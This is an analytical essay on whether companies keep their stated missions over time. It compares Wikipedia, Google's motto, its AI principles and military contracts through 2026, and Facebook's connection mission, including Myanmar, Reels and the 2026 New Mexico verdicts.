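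The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has largely kept its mission for more than 20 years. Its mission statement includes an unusually specific promise to keep useful information from its projects online "free of charge, in perpetuity". Wikipedia remains free and carries no advertising. However, the foundation has sold data services to large technology companies since 2021, and in 2022 volunteer editors objected to fundraising banners that they thought exaggerated its need for money. Some also criticise the growth of its staff and reserves, which is closer to Tremblay-Boire's administrative drift than to giving up the mission for money.

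Its nonprofit form doesn't explain this record, because edX was a nonprofit too. Wikipedia differs from edX in that nobody could gain much by buying it. Volunteers write the articles under a licence that lets anyone copy them, so if a new owner introduced advertising, the writers could leave and take copies of the articles with them. In 2002, before the foundation existed, many Spanish-speaking volunteers copied the Spanish articles and started a rival encyclopedia because they feared that advertisements were coming. Wikipedia's costs are also modest for one of the world's most visited websites, and millions of small donors pay most of them, so no single funder can dictate terms.

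A leading AI developer differs on nearly all of these points. Its most valuable models are usually secret, its researchers are expensive, and it needs billions of dollars from a few large investors or partners. Employees who thought it had abandoned its mission could resign, as Wikipedia's volunteers did, but couldn't take the models or the computers with them.

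## Google from "don't be evil" to its AI principles

Google's employees couldn't have taken its search engine with them either, but they have repeatedly tried to hold the company to its stated principles. In 2018 thousands of them protested against a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Google gave it up. When about a thousand protested against a much broader contract in 2026, Google went ahead with it. Between the two protests, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, and later removed it. Google's history therefore lets us compare a vague motto with a specific list at the same company.

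### Advertising and the founders' letter

Sergey Brin and Larry Page described Google in "The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine" (1998), while they were graduate students at Stanford. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" and away from what consumers need. Google's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have difficulty justifying that result to those advertisers.

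Google began selling advertisements in 2000. Advertising brought in nearly all of its revenue when it went public in 2004, and about three-quarters of its parent company's revenue in 2024. Google didn't break its word by selling advertisements, because Brin and Page had made a prediction, not a promise. But they made it before they had any reason to play the problem down, so it is better evidence about Google's incentives than most of what the company published later. In 2019 Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, complained that search was getting too close to the money, in an email that became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The email shows that the pressure Brin and Page had predicted was real, but not how much it affected search results.

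Google adopted its motto around the time it started selling advertisements. Paul Buchheit, the engineer who later created Gmail, recalled suggesting "don't be evil" at a meeting about company values in early 2000, though other accounts give a different year or credit his colleague Amit Patel. Buchheit wanted a value that would be hard to remove once adopted. He also meant it as a jab at competitors he thought were exploiting their users.

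Eric Schmidt, who became chief executive in 2001, said years later that he had at first thought "don't be evil" was the stupidest rule ever. Then he attended a meeting where an engineer called an advertising product evil, and the company eventually dropped it. The theory of aspirational talk predicts this kind of effect. But Schmidt had an interest in telling the story, and nobody recorded how often meetings passed without such an objection.

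Page presented the motto "don't be evil" to investors in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, part of the 2004 prospectus. He wrote that shareholders would be better served in the long term by a company that did good things for the world, "even if we forgo some short term gains". The promise is weaker than it may seem, because Page expected good conduct to be profitable eventually. He was offering to postpone profit, which any patient investor might want, and didn't discuss what Google would do if good conduct never became profitable. Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* described the motto as the company's "moral compass" for hard choices.

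Page made a more specific commitment in the same letter, writing that Google did not accept payment for its search results or for including anyone in them. In 2012 Google started charging shops to appear in its product search, which it renamed Google Shopping. It labelled these listings as sponsored, and its ordinary results remained unpaid. Critics could still compare the new policy with the 2004 letter and show where it departed from the commitment.

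Page also asked investors to accept shares with one vote each, while existing holders kept shares with ten. He, Brin and Schmidt would control 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors together 61.4%. He argued that this would help Google meet its "responsibility to the world". Page and Brin still hold a little over half the votes, so no activist investor could force changes on Google like those at Etsy. But the arrangement also protects the founders if they choose to abandon their promises.

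### China

In January 2006 Google opened google.cn, a search engine that left out results the Chinese government objected to. Google told users when it had removed results, and kept Gmail and its blogging service off servers in China so that the authorities there couldn't demand users' data. People in China could already reach Google's main site, but government filtering made it slow and often unavailable.

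Schmidt defended the decision that month by saying that Google had used an "evil scale" and judged that not serving China at all was worse. He may have been sincere, and many Chinese users probably did get better information from google.cn than they could have found elsewhere. But his defense also shows how little the motto ruled out. Google could have cited it for either choice, so it did not have to change the wording when it changed its conduct.

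On 12 January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property, and that one of their aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it was no longer willing to censor its search results in China. In March it began redirecting google.cn visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site, and it soon lost most of its Chinese search business.

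Google's decision to give up its position in China, a market of nearly 400 million internet users, is some of the best evidence that its values affected its conduct. But Google gave up less than that number suggests. It had about a third of the Chinese search market, well behind Baidu, and analysts thought China supplied only a percent or two of its revenue. The break-in also gave Google a security reason to leave, which would have applied to a company without its motto.

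### Project Maven and the motto's demotion

The first widely reported edit had little effect. In October 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, whose code of conduct told employees to "do the right thing" by following the law, acting honourably and treating each other with respect (Basu, 2015). News stories announced that the motto had gone, but Google kept a separate code. Alphabet's code left out the slogan but kept the explanation found in an older version of Google's *Code of Conduct*, whose preface opens with "Don't be evil" and says the phrase also covers doing the right thing more generally, including following the law and acting honourably.

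In 2017 Google took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Most employees learned of it only when the press reported it in March 2018. More than 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". They answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work by saying that Google's history, motto and reach into billions of lives set it apart. Dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract.

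The motto probably helped, because employees could accuse Google of breaking its own standard rather than theirs. But they also had leverage, since roughly one in 21 of Alphabet's approximately 85,000 employees had signed, and good AI researchers were hard to replace. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that a company will struggle to drop a mission that attracted its staff, which seems to have happened with Maven. The concession was also cheap. Google had told staff that the contract was worth at least $9 million, a trivial sum for the company, though internal emails suggested that some executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year. Google still completed the agreed work, and in March 2019 The Intercept reported that the contractor taking over would use Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of the project.

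During this dispute, Google changed the preface to its code of conduct. The Internet Archive's copies show the old preface on 21 April 2018 and a new one on 4 May. The old preface described the code as one of the ways "we put 'Don't be evil' into practice". The preface now describes it as one of the ways "we put Google's values into practice" and no longer includes the paragraph explaining the motto.

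Google did not delete the motto altogether, though many people believe it did. Google last updated its current code on 17 January 2024, and that version was still on Alphabet's website in mid-2026. In the final line, Google writes "And remember... don't be evil" and tells employees to speak up about anything they think isn't right. Three former employees cited the motto when they sued Google for firing them.

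An outsider who took this edit as a warning would have wrongly predicted what Google did next. About a month after moving its best-known ethical statement from the top of its code of conduct to the bottom, Google gave up its Maven military contract and adopted the strictest limits on itself that it had ever published. Google never explained the edit in detail, and the people who revised the code may have had nothing to do with Maven.

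### What the 2018 list ruled out

On 7 June 2018, about a week after Google said it would leave Maven, Pichai published seven principles for AI. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Most of them were aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. The unusual part was a list of four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI:

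- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Even the items on this list varied in strength. The item on overall harm let Google proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so it committed Google only to weighing the two. The item on surveillance depended on norms that governments dispute. Only the item on weapons named a kind of product that an outsider could recognise, and even there Google could argue about a product's principal purpose. It could have defended Maven by saying that the software labelled objects in video and didn't fire anything. Google also said it would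 keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. This is the clearest case of Google citing the principles as a reason to turn down money. But it also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the work, and most observers expected Amazon to win, so Google may have given up only a small chance of winning.

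The principles did less to stop Dragonfly, a censored search app for China that Google had been working on since 2017. Outsiders learned of the project only because employees leaked it, and The Intercept reported it in August 2018, two months after Google published its principles. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, arguing that the principles were not enough, since the work had continued in secret after Google adopted them. Google's privacy staff also objected that the project team had bypassed them. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Google never launched the app, so it didn't go back on its 2010 refusal to censor, but it had spent more than a year preparing to do so.

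Google returned to military customers through its cloud business. In 2021 it and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google said that Nimbus was not for highly sensitive or classified military work. In December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. TIME reported that they considered the contracts a violation of Google's AI rules. In January 2025 The Washington Post published internal documents showing that Google employees had worked to give Israel's military more access to the company's AI tools after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

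None of this clearly broke the ban on weapons, because renting out general-purpose computing differs from designing a weapon. But the contracts made the ban more awkward to keep. By then Google had also made the list look less permanent. The May 2024 version of its *AI Principles* follows the four items with a caveat that the 2018 blog post lacks: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

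### The February 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four items from its list of exclusions. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post largely about the company's annual report on the subject. The principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Manyika and Hassabis said that Google was updating its principles, but did not mention weapons or the list's removal.

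Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments, the G7 and standards bodies had published frameworks of their own. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI, and they thought democracies should lead and work with companies to build AI that "supports national security".

The argument about other frameworks is weak, because a new standard can replace an old rule only if it covers the same conduct. The US risk management framework that Manyika and Hassabis cited is voluntary and doesn't forbid weapons work. The argument about general-purpose technology is better, since a model that summarises contracts can also summarise intelligence reports, which makes it hard to say what the model is for, but this justifies clarifying the ban more than dropping it. Only the argument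 about competition between countries supports doing military work. Someone who accepts that argument could call the change adaptation in Tremblay-Boire's sense, but it could equally be called drift, because Google had spent years trying to win defence contracts.

Critics mostly objected to what replaced the list. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) accused Google of backtracking on its own principles. In its revised *AI Principles*, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called this reference to human rights "almost meaningless". On 19 February, Senator Markey's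 office (2025) published a letter telling Pichai that Google seemed to have reversed a key promise.

The critics are right that the new text is much harder to break. It removes the exclusions but retains Google's 2018 promise to weigh benefits against risks, and an outsider can't easily prove that a company weighed them badly.

### Military work since the revision

Five months later, in July 2025, Google was one of four AI companies to sign contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Google's 2018 list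 of the military work it meant to continue did not include warfighting.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. The agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Classified networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires it to help adjust Google's safety settings and filters at the government's request.

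Lawyers and researchers told *Fortune* that the limits on surveillance and weapons in Google's deal with the Pentagon imposed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, and that the terms looked weaker than OpenAI's (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so the comparison is uncertain. Google defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security, since it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard terms. It also said it still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

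The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 employees published a protest letter hours before news of the deal came out. They wrote that Google could guarantee it would not become associated with harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work. According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, more than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly. The number of signatories later reached about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue.

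The protest was much smaller than the one in 2018, involving roughly one employee in 190 instead of one in 21. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told *Fortune* that layoffs had weakened staff, and that organising was harder because Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal.

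Refusing had also become riskier. Anthropic had declined similar terms, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and telling the military and its contractors to stop using its products. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without that risk. Alphabet's annual revenue is around $400 billion, so fear of exclusion and hopes of larger cloud contracts probably mattered more than the $200 million payment.

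Employees kept objecting. In May, DeepMind staff in the UK began trying to form a union, which would be the first at a leading AI laboratory, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and that she told colleagues she no longer believed the technology would benefit society. By late October, the BBC had reported that others had left or were preparing to leave, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes). Google had not withdrawn from the agreement.

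### Whether the list bound more than the motto

| Commitment | First departure or serious test | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't be evil" (about 2000) | Disputed; censored search in China in 2006 is an early candidate | Google moved it out of the preface in 2018 but kept it in the last line |
| No payment for inclusion in search results (2004) | 2012, for product listings, after eight years | Google left the founders' letter unchanged |
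| No more censored search in China (2010) | 2017, when work on Dragonfly began, after seven years; Google never launched it | Google did not withdraw the statement |
| No AI for weapons (2018) | Disputed; the contracts of 2025 and 2026 are the strongest candidates | Google removed it in 2025, after six years and eight months |

Google kept its specific commitments for roughly seven or eight years before abandoning them or preparing to. Four commitments from one famous company are far too few to establish a base rate, but they suggest that an outsider shouldn't assume a voluntary promise will last for decades. The motto has lasted longest, in that it is still in the code of conduct, probably because keeping it requires so little of Google.

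Changes to Google's wording did not reliably predict changes in its conduct. Google entered China and began charging for product listings without changing its wording, and its conduct became stricter soon after it demoted the motto. But the removal of the list in February 2025 was a good reason to expect more weapons-related work, because the deleted text had named a particular activity. Cloud contracts had already strained the principles for years, but Google did not agree to build military prototypes until five months after the removal, and the classified deal came nearly 15 months after it.

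It's less clear that the list would have stopped Google if it had stayed in place. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, his account of resigning after campaigning against the deal, Turner reports that Hassabis insisted the AI principles "haven't changed". The wording did change, so this is literally false, but it has some merit as a claim about substance. A general-purpose model's principal purpose is not to injure people, so Google might have argued that supplying one to the Pentagon was compatible with the 2018 wording. But Google had also promised not to deploy AI where its "implementation" directly facilitated injury, which would seem to cover a model that helps to choose targets. Google could no longer have known whether it was keeping that promise, because it had accepted that it could not veto how the Pentagon used its models.

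The list seems to have bound Google somewhat more than the motto did. Google cited it when withdrawing from the competition for a $10 billion contract, and later found it inconvenient enough to delete. But Google adopted the list when staff were powerful and the contracts at stake were small, and removed it when staff were weaker and the government had become a more important customer. New leaders or owners can't explain the reversal, because Pichai was chief executive and the founders held a majority of the votes throughout. Any force the list had came largely from people who could cause trouble for Google if it ignored the list, and Google could remove it without anyone's permission.

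## Facebook's mission to connect the world

Facebook's critics often object to what the company did while carrying out its mission, whereas Google's mostly accuse it of weakening or breaking its promises. For more than a decade Facebook said it wanted to connect people, and it connected billions of them. It also grew rich by selling advertisers access to them. In October 2021 the company renamed itself Meta, keeping the old name for its original social network.

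### A mission that paid

In February 2010, well before Facebook listed its shares, its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thanked users in a letter for progress "towards making the world more open and connected" (Los Angeles Times, 2012). Two years later, in *Facebook IPO*, Zuckerberg (2012) told investors that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company" and existed to accomplish that same social mission. He also wrote that "we make money to build better services", rather than building services to make money. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines Facebook's 'social mission'* described the letter as a possible warning to shareholders who expected Facebook to put dividends first. Zuckerberg held more than half the votes, so he could have ignored those shareholders.

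He rarely needed to, because pursuing the mission also served the shareholders' interests. Each person who joined gave other people a reason to join and gave advertisers another customer to reach. Facebook had almost 850 million monthly users at the end of 2011 and now has more than 3 billion. Its advertising revenue rose from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

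Facebook's growth is therefore very weak evidence that it was committed to its mission, because a company that cared only about money would have connected people just as eagerly. To learn more, an outsider would have needed to see what Facebook did when connecting people was harmful or when something else was more profitable.

### The Bosworth memo

In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, posted a memo for employees called "The Ugly". Santa Clara University has published part of it, in which he wrote that Facebook believed so deeply in connecting people that anything that connected more of them more often was "de facto good". He admitted that a connection might lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack, but concluded that "all the work we do in growth is justified". That work included what he called questionable practices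 for importing contacts from users' address books. Engadget's *Leaked Facebook memo* (2018) described the reasoning as the ends justifying the means.

Bosworth treated connecting people as good in itself, and wrote that Facebook was not pursuing growth for its stock price. On this view, harm to some people could not count as a reason to stop. His position is consistent with the wording of Facebook's mission, to "make the world more open and connected."

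BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, and Bosworth and Zuckerberg both disavowed it. Bosworth said he had not agreed with the post even when he wrote it (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own provocative memo*). He said he had meant to be provocative, and that the resulting debate "helped shape our tools for the better" (VentureBeat, 2018). Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with the memo. "We've never believed the ends justify the means," he added, citing the company's new mission as proof that it knew connecting people was not enough (BuzzFeed News, *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*).

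They said this during a scandal over users' data, when they would have wanted to disown the memo even if they had once agreed with it. Still, the memo was a single post meant to start an argument, not company policy. It is good evidence that a senior manager could derive an extreme conclusion from the mission, but weak evidence of how often managers acted on that conclusion.

### Internet.org and Free Basics

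Facebook also tried to connect people who had no internet access. In August 2013 it launched Internet.org with six other technology companies, and Zuckerberg published a paper titled "Is Connectivity a Human Right?" The main product was an app, later called Free Basics, that let customers visit a limited set of websites without using their data allowance. Local telephone companies carried the traffic for free, hoping that users would later pay for the rest of the internet. Facebook said that half of the people who came online this way were paying for data within 30 days.

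Many Indians objected that Free Basics would let Facebook decide which websites poor people could see, and that start-ups outside the app would struggle to compete with those inside it. In December 2015, while India's telecoms regulator was consulting the public, Facebook urged its Indian users to send the regulator a ready-made message supporting Free Basics. The regulator complained that these messages didn't answer the questions it had asked. On 8 February 2016 it banned telephone companies from charging different prices for different online content, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

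Facebook could reasonably argue that some internet access was better than none. Its critics could reply that a company whose mission was an open world was offering a closed selection of websites. Whichever side was right, Facebook would have gained future advertising customers from the product. The Indian dispute was about the terms on which Facebook should connect people, which its mission statement didn't mention.

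### Myanmar

In Myanmar, the harm was much worse. Few people there had mobile phones until 2014, when the government let foreign telephone companies into the market and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50. Within four years Facebook had roughly 20 million users in a country of about 53 million. Free Basics was available there from June 2016 until September 2017. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two of Facebook's content reviewers spoke Burmese.

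In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Soldiers, nationalists and Buddhist monks had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, and the army had secretly run fake pages there. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a "useful instrument" for people seeking to spread hate, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

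Facebook commissioned an assessment of its role in Myanmar from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR found that people had used Facebook to incite violence offline. The company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this before 2018. By the time the assessment was published, it had removed accounts belonging to the army's commander-in-chief and other officers, and it was hiring about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. BSR also noted that Facebook had greatly widened freedom of expression in Myanmar, and that the company could not fix the country's deeper problems alone.

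Neither investigation could establish how many people would have died without Facebook. The army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, so it did not need social media to carry out mass expulsions. Research from Germany makes it plausible that Facebook had some effect. In "Fanning the Flames of Hate" (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts were more common on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used it. This difference largely disappeared during local internet outages.

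### Keeping a badly specified mission

Facebook kept to its mission in Myanmar. It set out to connect people and did so extraordinarily quickly, with disastrous results. In the table comparing wording with conduct, it belongs in the cell where neither has changed. The mission specified a means, connection, which Facebook's founder assumed would lead to good ends, and it included no limit on how fast the company should pursue connection and no requirement to do so safely.

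An outsider assessing Facebook in 2012 should have estimated both how likely the company was to keep connecting people and how likely that was to be good for the world on balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that these probabilities were 95% and 60%. If the good depends on both, its probability is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Certainty that Facebook would keep connecting people would have raised this only to 60%, while evidence that raised the second estimate to 80% would have raised it to 76%. Most of the useful research would therefore have been into what happens when millions of people join a social network quickly, and very little into whether Zuckerberg was sincere.

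The remedies differ too. If a company abandons a good mission, critics can try to hold it to the mission's wording, as Google's employees did. If a company faithfully pursues a badly specified mission, holding it to the wording makes matters worse, and somebody has to change the mission or limit what the company may do to pursue it. In Facebook's case, India's regulator limited what the company could do, and Zuckerberg later changed the mission.

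### Bringing the world closer together

In February 2017 Zuckerberg published a long letter called "Building Global Community". He wrote that Facebook had spent a decade connecting friends and families and would next focus on "developing the social infrastructure for community" (Fortune, 2017). On 22 June he announced a new mission, to "give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together". Jin (2017) said in *Our First Communities Summit and New Tools For Group Admins* that this mission would guide the company's work for the next decade.

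Zuckerberg explained the change by telling the audience he had once thought that giving people a voice and helping them connect "would make the world better by itself" (SiliconANGLE, 2017). He said it had in many ways, but society was still divided. Companies rarely admit that the theory behind their mission was incomplete, and Tremblay-Boire's term, mission adaptation, fits the change well. But the change also suited Facebook commercially, because active groups bring people back to the site, where they see more advertisements.

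Facebook introduced new products along with the new wording. It gave the people who run groups statistics about their members and better tools for removing troublemakers. It also added welcome posts and badges (Deve, 2017, *New Features for Groups to Build Communities*) and began a trial of collaborations between groups and brands (Archibong, 2019, *Why We Build*). According to WGBH (2017), the company had also been testing algorithms that suggested groups to users. KQED observed at the time that it was unclear how such tools would bring the world together.

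Zuckerberg attached a number to the mission. According to Huddleston (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg's New Facebook Mission*, about 100 million people belonged to what Zuckerberg called "meaningful groups", and he hoped to reach 1 billion within "five years or so". In January 2021 he told investors that the figure had passed 600 million. Facebook does not appear to have announced reaching 1 billion when the five years ended in 2022. As with the emissions targets that companies stopped reporting, the lack of an announcement suggests that it fell short. Facebook also decided which groups were meaningful, so outsiders could not have checked the count.

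Facebook already knew that its group tools were leading people to extremist groups. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that an internal presentation from 2016 had found that 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendations. Such groups can fit the wording of Facebook's mission, since they also bring people closer together. Facebook stopped recommending political groups to Americans before the 2020 election and later made the change permanent.

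Facebook's most costly step came in January 2018, when it began ranking posts in its main feed to favour those likely to start conversations among friends and family. Zuckerberg warned that people would spend less time on the site. He soon reported that earlier changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each daily user. Giving up time it could have sold to advertisers is better evidence of commitment than any of the new tools. However, documents leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook's own researchers thought the new ranking favoured angry political posts, because those also start conversations.

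### Friends' posts as a measure of drift

An antitrust case later produced unusually good figures on what people do with Facebook. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of monopolising services for keeping up with friends and family by buying Instagram, a photo-sharing app, in 2012 and WhatsApp, a messaging app, in 2014. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, partly because its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

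To identify Meta's competitors, Boasberg had to establish how Americans spend their time on its apps. The district court's figures are below. The 2023 shares are rough calculations from the declines he reported.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content, early 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Fall over the previous two years | Almost a quarter | More than a third |
| Implied share, early 2023 | About 22% | About 11% |
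| Friends' original posts as a share of posts in the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |
| Growth in the share of time spent on Reels over two years | More than doubled | More than tripled |

Reels are short videos by strangers, which an algorithm chooses for each user. A decade earlier, both apps had mainly shown posts from friends and were known for it, so Grimes and colleagues would probably call the change drift. But the change doesn't clearly contradict Meta's published text, which never mentioned friends. In its annual report for 2024, Meta changed the mission again, to building "the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible", a description that almost any app could fit.

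Boasberg attributed the shift to several causes, most of them outside Meta's control. Smartphones let people send news to a group chat instead of posting it to a thousand acquaintances. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and algorithms became better at choosing which videos to show. Users' friend lists filled up with people they no longer knew, and posting in public went out of fashion. After TikTok arrived in the US in 2018 with a feed of strangers' videos, Meta copied the feed to keep its users. According to an internal presentation, Instagram was running out of friends' posts to show.

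Meta had also run an experiment in which Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and neither group noticeably changed how long it spent on the app. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, the users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. In surveys, people said they wanted more posts from friends, but Boasberg gave more weight to their behavior. He saw a "profit-maximizing corporation giving its customers what they want", and could not believe that consumers would prefer the apps as they were a decade ago.

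This is the best defence of Meta's record, and it rebuts the charge that the company hid people's friends from them against their will. But time spent is a doubtful measure of what people want. In "The Welfare Effects of Social Media" (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random selection of American users to leave Facebook for four weeks. The typical user wanted about $100 to leave, which suggests they valued it highly. Yet those who left became slightly happier and less polarised, and knew less about the news.

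The shares also exaggerate the loss of contact between friends. If someone spends 20 of their 60 minutes on Instagram looking at friends' content, and Reels then adds 30 minutes, the friends' share falls from 33% to 22%, although the person sees as much of their friends as before. The figures also leave out much of the private messaging that has replaced public posts. And Meta had a legal interest in making the share look small, because the less its apps depended on friends, the harder it was to call it a monopolist in connecting them. Four months after the ruling, a lawyer defending Meta in a different case told jurors that it "designs its apps to help people connect with friends and family" (Newsday, 2026). Both descriptions are partly true, but Meta emphasised the one that helped it in each case.

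Meta changed its conduct when showing people videos from strangers became the better way to hold their attention. Reels at first earned less per minute than older features, so Meta gave up some short-term revenue to avoid losing users to TikTok. For forecasters, Meta's pursuit of growth and attention has been a more reliable guide to its conduct than either version of its mission about connection.

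### What juries found in 2026

In 2026, juries in New Mexico considered twice whether Meta had told the truth about the results of its mission, which is a separate question from whether it pursued that mission well. In March, a jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements about how safe its platforms were for children, and penalized it $375 million. Newsday reports that the jurors considered specific statements by Zuckerberg, by the head of Instagram and by Meta's head of safety. A judge later ordered further payments, which brought the total to $942 million, and required new safeguards such as age checks, according to ABC News' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026).

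The second case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. In September, jurors found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer law 43,899,720 times. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that they sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions. The largest category involved Meta's promises after the scandal to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who had misused data and notify everyone affected.

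At the trial the state also quoted a 2010 article in which Zuckerberg told users that they controlled how Facebook shared their information and that "we do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone". In October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. He found that the promise of control was false (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*) and called the company's statements part of a "coherent strategy designed to mislead the public" (Picchi, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers*). The promise not to sell data is harder to judge, because the quiz's developer, not Facebook, sold the data.

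Meta is appealing the $25 billion judgment and said after the March verdict that it would appeal that too. In the privacy case, its lawyers argued that the state had proved neither misleading statements nor harm to people in New Mexico. According to Schuettler, the jurors rejected the state's claims that Facebook had made false statements about removing harmful content, including misinformation about Covid-19. Meta says it invests heavily in safety, is open about the difficulty of finding everything harmful, and removes an estimated 99% of content that breaks its rules. Documents leaked in 2021 gave an internal estimate of only 3% to 5% for hate speech, though the figures come from different years and may not measure the same thing.

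In an August settlement with nearly every state, Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). Neither the settlement nor a Los Angeles jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube in March was a finding that anyone lied. The verdict concerned negligence and a failure to warn users of dangers, according to Good Morning America (2026).

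The New Mexico verdicts are nevertheless a good reason to discount what Meta says about its own safety record. They also show that a court can examine particular claims, in this case about data and safety. The jurors were not asked to judge whether Facebook had brought the world closer together.

### WhatsApp's promise to carry no advertising

Meta's history includes one promise as specific as Google's list of banned AI applications, and it originally came from WhatsApp. Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded WhatsApp in 2009 after working at Yahoo, where they had grown tired of advertising. In their 2012 blog post "Why we don't sell ads", they warned that when a company sells advertising, its users are the product. Instead of selling ads, WhatsApp charged some users about a dollar a year.

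Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014 for about $19 billion. Jan Koum, WhatsApp's co-founder, told users that they could still count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication" and that he would not have agreed to a deal that compromised the company's principles. An outsider had good reason to believe that he meant it, but the price was a reason for doubt, because Facebook earned nearly all its money from advertising and WhatsApp had hardly any revenue.

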